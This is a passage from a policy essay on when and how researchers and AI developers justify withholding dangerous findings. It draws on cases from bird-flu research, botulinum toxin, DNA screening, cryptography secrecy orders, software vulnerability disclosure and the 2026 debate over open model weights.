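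Lewis and colleagues also warn that a late attempt at secrecy can backfire, because a public argument over whether to release something draws attention to it, and hostile groups can learn from it which methods experts fear. The H5N1 dispute lasted months and involved several governments. The board wanted scientists to identify such problems early in a project.

### Four criteria for holding back

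In its draft report of November 2012, the board tried to turn this experience into general criteria. It listed four features of H5N1 research that might justify changing what scientists publish, when they publish it, or who receives it. A study did not need all four, since one could be serious enough to decide the matter. The criteria differ in how far someone without the secret details could check them:

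| The board's criterion | What outsiders can check without the details |
|---|---|
| The research produces a virus that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or is otherwise more harmful | Whether the reported result would be serious if true, but not how strong the data are |
| The harm could happen soon | How fast the necessary skills and equipment are spreading |
| Defences are missing, inadequate or hard to supply | Usually a good deal, from public information about vaccines and treatments |
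| Misuse would take little further information, and skills and materials that are easy to obtain | Very little, because the answer depends on what the details contain |

The criterion about defences also helps show when secrecy should end. The board wrote that better defences could change its judgement, and that scientists might sometimes delay publishing a finding until such defences were widely available. A developer could similarly commit to reconsidering whether to publish a model's weights once, for example, software makers have repaired a certain class of flaws. Outsiders could then follow the repairs even though they could not examine the model.

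### Botulinum toxin "type H"

In 2013 scientists withheld a result on the grounds that there was no defence against the toxin involved, and outsiders could not easily check whether that was true. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department had studied bacteria from a baby with botulism, a paralysing illness, and reported that the bacteria made a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. Scientists had recognised only seven types, A to G, the last discovered four decades earlier. In the researchers' tests, none of the antitoxins for the known types stopped type H.

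Barash, Arnon and their colleagues described the toxin in two papers for *The Journal of Infectious Diseases*. Scientists who report a new gene normally put its sequence in a public database so that others can study it. Barash, Arnon and their colleagues asked the journal for permission to withhold the sequence because it might have made the toxin easier to obtain. The journal agreed, and it did not remove anything they wanted to print.

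David Hooper and Martin Hirsch explained the decision in an editorial published with the papers. As quoted by Lewis and colleagues, the journal allowed the omission because "no antitoxins as yet have been developed" against the new toxin. That is a good reason in several respects. It identifies what the papers left out and the danger that justified leaving it out, and it implies that the sequence could be published once doctors had a treatment. It is also a factual claim that a laboratory could disprove.

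But a laboratory needed the bacteria or the toxin to do that, and at first hardly any had them. Lewis and colleagues point out that the restriction severely reduced the number of research groups that could work on a treatment. It also reduced the number that could check the original finding. The journal was withholding the sequence because no treatment was known, but without the material, other scientists could not easily find out whether one existed.

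Once the Californian researchers shared the bacteria, other laboratories contradicted both parts of the claim. Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2016 that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The toxin was also less novel than the name "type H" implied. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, its gene resembles a combination of genes for known types, so scientists renamed it. Government scientists had published a draft of the bacteria's genome by the end of 2014, which ended the secrecy.

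The original researchers had some grounds for concern. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, existing antitoxins are considerably less effective against this toxin than against the standard ones. But the journal's reason, that no antitoxin worked, was wrong. If the researchers had given the bacteria to two or three qualified laboratories before publishing, they might have discovered the error without releasing the sequence to anyone else.

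Lewis and colleagues describe the researchers as trying to act responsibly. But a laboratory that alone holds an important sample has a head start on its rivals, whatever its motive. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who had served on the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, raised this problem in a commentary on the new results, writing that it is unethical to impede competing researchers "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". He also warned that too much government regulation could slow the development of treatments. Outsiders had similar difficulty judging Meta's motives for withholding Muse Spark.

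The likely scale of harm also affects how much secrecy makes sense. Lewis and colleagues thought that the worst plausible use of type H was as a weapon of terror, not as a cause of global catastrophe, and that the need for faster risk assessment might therefore favour at least limited disclosure. The H5N1 board feared a pandemic, which would justify more caution about a single mistake. Readers cannot make this comparison if they are told only that material is "dangerous".

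The case is a warning to AI developers about claims such as "no adequate safeguard exists". A company might withhold weights because it believes that nobody can prevent a certain misuse or defend against a certain attack. If it lets no outside experts work with the model, they are less likely to correct that belief if it is wrong. The company would then keep the weights private longer than it needed to, in good faith and with a reason that sounded specific.

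### Microsoft's test of DNA screening

Scientists at Microsoft had to decide what to publish about a weakness in the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order check who their customers are and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI design tools make the comparison harder because they can generate proteins whose sequences don't resemble the known ones. Microsoft worked with a consortium of more than 40 DNA companies to find out how serious the problem was.

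Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that screening software could not reliably detect redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing the results in *Science* in October 2025, as *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*. The improved software detected far more of the designs but still missed some. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, conclude from this that defenders can strengthen such tools when they get an early warning and something to test them on.

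The reviewers disagreed about how much it was safe to say. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which collaborated on the project, described an earlier report on it at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Twist and Microsoft published that report only after long discussions of the risk. Diggans said reviewers' opinions varied widely, depending on how much risk each would tolerate. The most cautious tended to have the most influence, because authors removed material until nobody objected.

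A reader who sees only the published version of such a report cannot tell whether every reviewer thought a missing passage was dangerous or only one did. In the H5N1 case, the public knew that the board had voted 12 to 6. Diggans wanted scientists to agree on categories of information hazard and a common way to argue about them, so that reviewers would at least be answering the same question.

By contrast, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the workshop that the reviewers of ESM3, the protein model described earlier, agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. That instruction probably reduced the confusion Diggans described, but it may also have produced agreement by leaving out the risks reviewers would have argued about. A developer that reports its experts' conclusion should therefore also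 report what it asked them.

Some disagreements about Microsoft's study could not be settled because nobody could responsibly collect the evidence needed. Diggans pointed out that researchers could not make the redesigned proteins in a laboratory to test whether they worked as weapons. The study could show that software failed to recognise a design, but not how harmful the design would be. In such cases, authors know little more than outsiders about how dangerous their results are, and they should say so. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could do some risky experiments under strict controls, which would help scientists make better predictions.

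### Tiered access through an independent body

Wittmann and colleagues published their main findings but restricted some of the data and code, which they placed under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and an author of the study, described the arrangement in *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). The researchers sorted the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, from low-risk summaries to the software used to produce the designs. A scientist who wants restricted material applies to IBBIS, and biosecurity experts decide whether the person and the purpose are legitimate. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they may use the material and whether they may share it.

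Readers learn from the published paper that they can request the restricted data and code through IBBIS, so they know that something is missing and that they should not apply to Microsoft for it. According to Horvitz, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to handle an information hazard. The NSABB had asked the US government for something similar in 2012, but nobody was offering to run such a system when *Science* and *Nature* had to decide what to do with the H5N1 papers.

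The scheme also lets IBBIS relax the restrictions as the danger declines, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the scheme running. These plans address a practical weakness of most promises of managed access, which may lapse when the money or interest runs out.

Under this arrangement, qualified outsiders can test much more than they could in the botulinum case. An approved scientist can examine the restricted data and repeat parts of the analysis, and a DNA screening company can check whether its own software has the weakness. Other readers have to rely on the published results and on the judgement of those who gained access.

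They also have to trust IBBIS to choose applicants fairly. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the study, worked at IBBIS, which also develops its own screening software. That expertise probably helps IBBIS judge requests, but a critic who wanted to challenge the study would be applying to an organisation connected to it. IBBIS could reduce this concern by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses and why, without identifying the applicants.

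The scheme would need changes to work for model weights. A scientist can use a restricted dataset to check a result, but someone who receives a powerful model's weights can use all of the model's abilities, including those unrelated to the check. An AI developer might therefore let outsiders run tests on its own computers and give the weights to very few of them or to none. As in the original scheme, the developer could still explain what it withheld and let somebody else decide who may see it.

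### Horsepox, and the results nobody hears about

Journals sometimes explain a decision to publish. In 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Canadian and American researchers who had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. The journal's committee on dual-use research said that the benefits, including possible improvements to vaccines, outweighed the risks. It also said that the researchers had used known methods and that the paper contained no new information that would specifically help someone make smallpox. Some biosecurity experts disagreed. Because the paper was public, they could compare it with earlier research and argue about whether it added anything new, as outsiders could later do with OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

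*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the horsepox paper with the H5N1 papers and other disputed studies that editors, committees or advisers decided to publish. Because the list can include only cases that became known, it could give the impression that review nearly always ends in publication. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. Nobody can say how often this happens or whether the researchers were right to do it. Outsiders would likewise have known nothing about Anthropic's Model 2 if the company had not disclosed it.

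*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* adds that only a minority of life science journals have written policies for assessing dual-use risks. At the other journals, authors who submit a worrying result may not know what standard the editors will apply, and readers may never learn that the editors applied one.

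## How do cryptography and computer security account for what they keep secret?

More than thirty years before the bird flu dispute, American cryptographers had a similar argument with their government. The NSA had long studied codes with little competition from universities. In the 1970s, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. According to an internal NSA history, the agency regarded the technique as classified, although Diffie and Hellman had developed it without access to any secrets.

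### Secrecy orders without reasons

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that was preparing a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that presenting the papers could expose the society and the authors to prosecution under arms export law. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the National Security Agency. The agency's director denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

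Meyer's legal theory had some basis. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that export rules covered technical data as well as equipment, and that officials had applied them to open scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might learn what was presented. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Faculty advisers presented some of the students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support, and the government took no action.

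The Patent Office had more direct power. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later the office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret from everyone except federal agents, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not justify the order, say how long it would last or explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978. It had never said what the danger was, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had found the inventions harmless or just wanted to end the bad publicity.

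In 1977 an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but warned that the foundation would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA cipher. It said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead. The NSF funded both, but Adleman's grant required him to let the foundation review any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days.

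### Voluntary review and why it faded

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a group representing universities, set up a nine-member committee to find a compromise. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The committee considered making authors submit their papers to the NSA, but rejected the idea partly because members felt unable to assess the need for secrecy. They had not sought security clearances, so they could not see the evidence.

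The committee recommended a voluntary system. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and, "to the extent feasible", explain any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result. Davida was the only committee member to vote against the plan. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

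By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended, but does not say what reasons the agency gave the authors. The agency's general reasons were better known. It feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would notice weaknesses in their existing ones. It also feared that new research would endanger American codes, which were slow to replace. Some equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes to last until 2030.

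Outsiders could argue with these reasons without knowing any secrets. Wallerstein himself pointed out that American businesses needed strong encryption to prevent fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security. Methods from that period of open research later came to protect online payments and much other internet traffic, which supports his point. Nobody outside the government can say how much intelligence the NSA lost as a result.

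The system faded as cryptography grew. In 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. An informal agreement could cover nearly all of them, but not the companies and foreign universities that later took up the subject. The NSA also disliked that the journal's reviewers would have a "blockbuster" paper by the time the agency read it.

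In 1989, Xerox sent the NSA a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, on new encryption methods. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it to an online discussion group. Voluntary consultation among AI developers might work while only a few companies can build the most capable models, but fail once many can.

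### How researchers disclose a software flaw

Researchers who find flaws in software usually keep them secret only for a while. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's vendor. The vendor confirms the problem, writes a patch and distributes it to users. The vendor or the finder then publishes an advisory that identifies the affected product and the fix. Full technical details may come out at the same time or later.

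Traditionally the vendor chose the date. Google's researchers followed that practice for more than a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team now sets the date itself:

| What happens after the private report | When Project Zero publishes the technical details |
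|---|---|
| The vendor releases a fix within 90 days | 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it |
| The vendor commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline | By day 120 at the latest |
| The vendor has no fix ready or close | Day 90 |
| The vendor says it will not fix the problem | As soon as the vendor says so |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

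Project Zero sets a deadline because it assumes that attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws it reports, so users may be in danger while it and the vendor stay quiet. If no one else knew about a flaw, the vendor could take its time. Project Zero also argues that vendors work faster under a deadline. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws on the team's list before it published the details. These are Google's own figures, and other things may have made vendors faster, but anyone can look up missed deadlines on the team's public tracker.

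Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that one of its reports usually describes a single step in an attack that needs several, and that anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably find another way in. It has made 10 exceptions in about 2,100 cases. The best known is for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in processor design, which it kept private for 216 days. It lists all ten publicly, so outsiders can check how often it departs from its rule.

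### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began to announce flaws before vendors had fixed them. Within about a week of privately reporting a flaw to the vendor, it now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the report date and the deadline. It leaves out how the flaw works and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find it.

Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, explained that a patch often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its driver, for example, but phone owners remain exposed until the phone's manufacturer includes the fix in an update. With an early notice, the manufacturer knows to ask the chip maker about the fix. Willis said the notices would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details or attack code.

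In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier worried that Google's notices might cause needless panic because they leave out how serious a flaw is. He also pointed out that Google is not neutral, since it may benefit when people lose confidence in a competitor's product.

The trial's results so far are limited. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the list of flaws reported in 2026, shows 57 cases closed by November 3. For 46 of them, the team did not know when the fix first reached a user's device. The trial's main purpose was to get fixes to users sooner, so the list can't show whether it worked.

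There is also little sign that vendors have become faster. By November 3, deadlines had passed for 46 of the flaws reported in 2026, and vendors had dealt with 37 of these, or about 80%, within 90 days. Between 2015 and mid-2025, they fixed about 85% within 90 days. The new sample is small and covers different products, so the drop may not mean that vendors have slowed down.

The lists address part of Schneier's concern about neutrality. Five of the six flaws still unfixed after their deadline were in Google's own products. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, the list for the previous year, shows that Google also took about 200 days to fix each of three flaws in BigWave, a component of its Pixel phones. Readers could see these delays without learning how any of the flaws worked.

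### Flaws that the US government keeps

Governments also find software flaws, and sometimes keep them secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. An agency that keeps a flaw secret can continue to use it, but everyone who runs the software remains exposed. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell the vendor.

The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects websites, for at least two years. Intelligence officials denied it and revealed the VEP to show that they normally disclosed such flaws. But Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that agencies largely failed to follow the process in its first years. Michael Daniel, formerly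 President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told her that only the NSA was reviewing flaws then, and not in the way the rules required.

In November 2017 the White House published a revised charter with four groups of criteria:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether the vendor would fix it and users would install the fix.
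- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military use:** how valuable the flaw is, and whether the government could get the same result another way.
- **Business:** how the government's relations with companies would suffer if people learned that it had known about the flaw.
- **Foreign relations:** how the decision would affect relations with other countries.

The charter says that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". To keep one secret, the government needs a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

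An official of the National Security Council chairs the review board. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the Office of Management and Budget, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The board has no members from software companies or the public. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, handles the paperwork.

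An agency that finds a flaw recommends whether to disclose it. The other agencies have five days to say how either decision would affect their work, and the board votes if they can't agree. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency that found it must do so within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year, or sooner if it learns that criminals or a foreign government are using the same flaw. Agencies don't have to submit flaws they buy under a confidentiality agreement or receive from a foreign government on similar terms.

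Since 2019 the law has required an annual classified report to Congress, with an unclassified appendix stating how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those flaws vendors then patched. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Reports on intelligence community participation in Vulnerabilities Equities Process of Federal Government*, also requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish each appendix. When Zetter wrote in early 2025, only the appendix for fiscal year 2023 had been published, although the requirement went back to 2018.

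The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is less than a page long. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year, including 10 it had decided in earlier years to keep secret. It did not know how many of the 39 had been patched, because intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

The figure of 39 means little without the number of flaws the government kept secret. Officials had previously said that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was still true in 2023, they kept about four, but the appendix would have been the same if they had kept forty. The ten reversals are more informative because they suggest that the annual review is not just a formality. But the government did not say what had changed. Zetter notes that if someone else had found those flaws, knowing this could have helped the public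 judge how risky it is to keep such secrets.

An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who released the appendix, told Zetter that the public also doesn't know how many of the board's decisions are unanimous, or how often agencies that want to use a flaw outvote those that want it fixed. The bird flu board, by comparison, published its vote and the minority's reasons. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, doubted that the VEP board could assess the risks reliably. She said that even a vendor often doesn't know which medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

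AI may make these judgements harder. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey of Columbia University and Michael Daniel argue that the government must change the process because AI is about to produce a flood of newly discovered flaws. If more people can find a flaw that the government has kept secret, the government has less reason to assume that it alone knows about it.

### A capability often has no patch

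Security researchers can promise to publish a flaw because the patch removes most of the danger. Once users have installed the patch, the details mainly help people who build and defend software. A model's capability often has no equivalent fix. Vendors can repair the flaws a model finds, which was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but anyone with the weights could use the model to search other software or later versions of the same software. If a model helps people design toxins, the remedy might be a new treatment or better screening of DNA orders. These can take years to develop, and each may stop only some kinds of misuse.

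Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made a broader version of this argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They wrote that digital systems are generally the easiest to patch at scale, while physical and social systems are much harder to change. AI does work that normally requires human intelligence, so people can misuse it to interfere with social relations, for instance through deception, and a software update won't fix that. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers could not assume, as security researchers often do, that publication would help defenders more than attackers.

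Elizabeth Seger and colleagues reached a similar but tentative view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought publishing AI models favours attackers more than publishing ordinary software does, but the balance depends on the model, its use, which parts the developer releases and whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Both papers predate models that find thousands of software flaws. The argument is weaker for those models than for persuasion or biology, because a defender who uses the model first can repair many of the flaws.

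The lack of a patch also makes it hard to set a deadline. Project Zero can choose 90 days because it has seen that vendors usually fix bugs in that time. An AI developer has no similar record of how long it takes to build defences against a new capability. It could commit to reviewing its decision on a set date, as the VEP board must do every year, but it could not responsibly promise to publish the weights by then whatever happened.

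### Who must be told, and who decides

Someone who finds a software flaw usually knows which vendor to tell, and the vendor can test the report and dispute it, so at least one outside party sees all the evidence before the public sees any. For a withheld model, there may be no such party. A developer that believes its model could help someone make a pathogen might inform health agencies or DNA companies, but none of them can fix the problem alone, and none can confirm the developer's claim without access to the model or its test results. When OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in internet cryptography, they reported them to the US government because no single company could fix every system that relied on the affected methods.

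The developer must then choose which defenders to help first. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, even those affected by the flaw. It has found that early sharing leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It also normally keeps reports about other companies' software from the rest of Google. A developer that gives selected companies early access to a powerful model faces the same problems, and has to explain why it chose those companies and excluded everyone else.

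In coordinated disclosure, the vendor would often prefer more time, but someone else sets the deadline. An AI developer discovers the capability, owns the model and may profit from keeping the weights private, so nobody outside the company can set a deadline. The developer is therefore more like a government agency that keeps a software flaw for its own use, particularly if the developer's staff use the private model in their work. The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) at least gives a vote to agencies whose main job is defence. A company would have to create that kind of opposition internally or bring it in from outside.

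Even without details, announcing that a model has a certain capability may reveal more than announcing that software has a flaw. An attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that Android contains another flaw, because Android always has more flaws. But if a developer announces that its model can do something experts thought impossible, rivals and attackers learn that it can be done. The announcement reveals much less if other developers have already reported the same capability.

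## Should developers have to justify withholding weights?

The law does not require AI developers to explain why they withhold weights, and rules borrowed from cryptography or software security would fit them badly. The arguments for and against requiring an explanation, by law or as a professional norm, come mostly from a related debate over whether governments should restrict open weights. The largest public dispute over that question took place in July 2026.

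### The July 2026 letter on open weights

The dispute began with Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter on July 24 asking policymakers to promote open weights. According to PPC Land, the letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied three days later. It had more than 270 by August 3.

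The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. Its signatories also argue that open weights help safety, because outside researchers can find and fix flaws in models they can examine, defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", not an assumption that closed models are safer.

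Google and OpenAI first abstained but signed the letter over the following weekend, although both keep the weights of their best models private. The signatories urged the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, but did not ask one another to explain why they withhold weights.

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign. In Anthropic's published reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while building defences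 would take years. He proposed mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and an exemption for weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities.

The signatories wanted evidence of harm before anyone restricts a release, whereas Amodei wanted test results before any release. The authorities would also learn something about closed models from Amodei's tests, but a company could pass them without explaining why it withheld its weights.

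### Private companies decide for everyone

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that developers decide whether to release weights solely on their own judgement, with no shared standards to guide them. They are worried about careless release, but the objection also applies to withholding. People who impose serious risks or losses on others owe them reasons. The developer of a very capable model does this whether it releases the weights or withholds them, because release may help attackers and withholding may leave hospitals, scientists and network defenders without a tool they need. It therefore owes the public an explanation in both cases.

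The 2025 AI safety forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guessed that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly because it would add a somewhat above 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. The author still thought the benefits were probably larger, because open weights help outside researchers study how humans might lose control of AI, a disaster to which the author gave roughly a 30% chance. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, which would remove much of the benefit.

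These numbers are one person's guesses, and the author calls them quite uncertain. But the reader could see which step to challenge because the author wrote them down. When a company makes a similar calculation in private, outsiders can't do that.

Companies often make decisions that affect strangers without explaining why, and an ordinary pricing decision needs no public defence. The argument for requiring developers to justify withholding weights works only where the effects are unusually large and people have no good substitute. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another model's weights affects hardly anybody.

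### Safety as a cover for profit

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Critics made a similar charge when the company declined to sign the July letter. Anthropic is not the only company with this motive. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) points out that Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models.

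The charge supports a duty to explain even if it is unfair to Anthropic. A company that sells access to a model gains from keeping the weights private whether or not the model is dangerous, so outsiders can't tell from that decision how dangerous the model is. If the company asks the public to believe that safety is the reason, it should supply evidence that doesn't depend on trusting its motives.

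Amodei's replies show that evidence helps when outsiders can check it. He conceded that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American companies from competition, and added that this "has never been my goal", which outsiders have no way to verify. He also said that many of the rules Anthropic supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, which anyone can check by reading the rules.

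A safety claim can be true even when it is profitable, since a model can be both dangerous to publish and lucrative to keep. Outsiders need to know whether the danger would be reason enough to withhold the weights if the company had nothing to gain. A company that says plainly that it keeps its weights to make money has already answered the charge that it is using safety to hide a commercial motive.

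### Results that nobody can repeat

The scientists who protested when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code relied on the long-standing principle that a scientific claim deserves belief only if other people can test it. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) makes the same point about weights, which let researchers replicate and extend a study. By this argument, a developer that publishes a claim but withholds what others need to test it must at least explain why.

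But a biologist who learns that a laboratory withheld its weights for fear of misuse still cannot run the model or repeat the work. The argument therefore supports managed access, or an independent check of the results, more directly than it supports a statement of reasons. A statement would still help a little, because the biologist could use it to decide whether to apply for access, wait, or build a substitute. The argument also applies only to developers who make scientific claims. A company that sells a chatbot and publishes no research on it owes scientists much less.

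### What other developers need to know

Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each will publish the weights only if it honestly believes that doing so would benefit the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why good intentions aren't enough. Each developer estimates the value of publishing with some error, and if one publishes by mistake, the caution of the other four achieves nothing. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be too high.

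In their model, publishing has a true value *V*, and each developer's estimate equals *V* plus a random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If *V* is negative, a single developer wrongly sees a benefit with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of *N* developers does so with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1. A single developer would then publish 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

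Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should begin by sharing their data and reasoning, which is an argument for explaining why weights are withheld. A developer about to publish would reconsider if it knew that four others had examined the same ability and held back because of it. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of nearly all their models private, so unless they give a reason, other developers can't tell whether they withheld a model's weights because of a dangerous ability or for commercial reasons.

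The developers could also correct for the curse without talking to each other, by requiring a larger expected benefit before they publish. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations with two developers and 1 with four. But to choose the threshold, a developer has to know roughly how many others have the same ability, and it will often know that only if those others tell it.

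This argument only partly supports public explanation. Developers could share their reasons privately, which would expose less to attackers. But a private channel among American companies would leave out universities, foreign laboratories and whoever reaches the capability next. Sharing reasons also may not produce agreement, as the split vote on the second bird flu paper showed. And other developers can ignore what they read. OpenAI published the dangerous-capability tests it used in deciding to release gpt-oss, but within weeks, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

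Too much deference would also be a mistake. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly favour their principle of conformity, under which people in such situations should act alone less often. A group can follow a wrong reason, such as the claim that no antitoxin worked against botulinum "type H". This is another argument for stating reasons publicly, because somebody may then notice the error.

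### When a restriction should end

A restriction imposed because of a danger should last only while the danger justifies it. If the developer never said what the danger was, nobody else can tell when the restriction should end. Trump and colleagues, who study biological AI, therefore want any embargo window to begin with a written account of what triggered it and what evidence would permit release. They warn that without this account, the embargo can become "a moat" or "a liability shield".

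*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model on the observation that withholding weights delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or wait for a foreign release. Many defenders can't use these routes as quickly.

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of obtaining an adequate substitute, so the probability of still lacking one after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would still lack a substitute. After two years, 15% and 25% would, so the restriction would hold back a larger share of the defenders than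 of the attackers it was meant for.

These rates are assumed, not measured. The situation also differs for casual attackers, who could never obtain a substitute on their own. Withholding the weights keeps the capability from them until someone else publishes an equivalent. A restriction aimed at foreign intelligence services may therefore lose its purpose within two years, while one aimed at amateurs may remain justified for longer. If a developer says only that it fears "misuse", outsiders cannot tell how long the restriction is likely to be justified.

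A developer could promise to review its decision every year without giving reasons, as the American government does with the software flaws it keeps secret. That would guard against the decision being neglected. But outsiders who didn't know the original reason couldn't judge whether the developer had reached a sensible conclusion in its review.

### Telling attackers where to look

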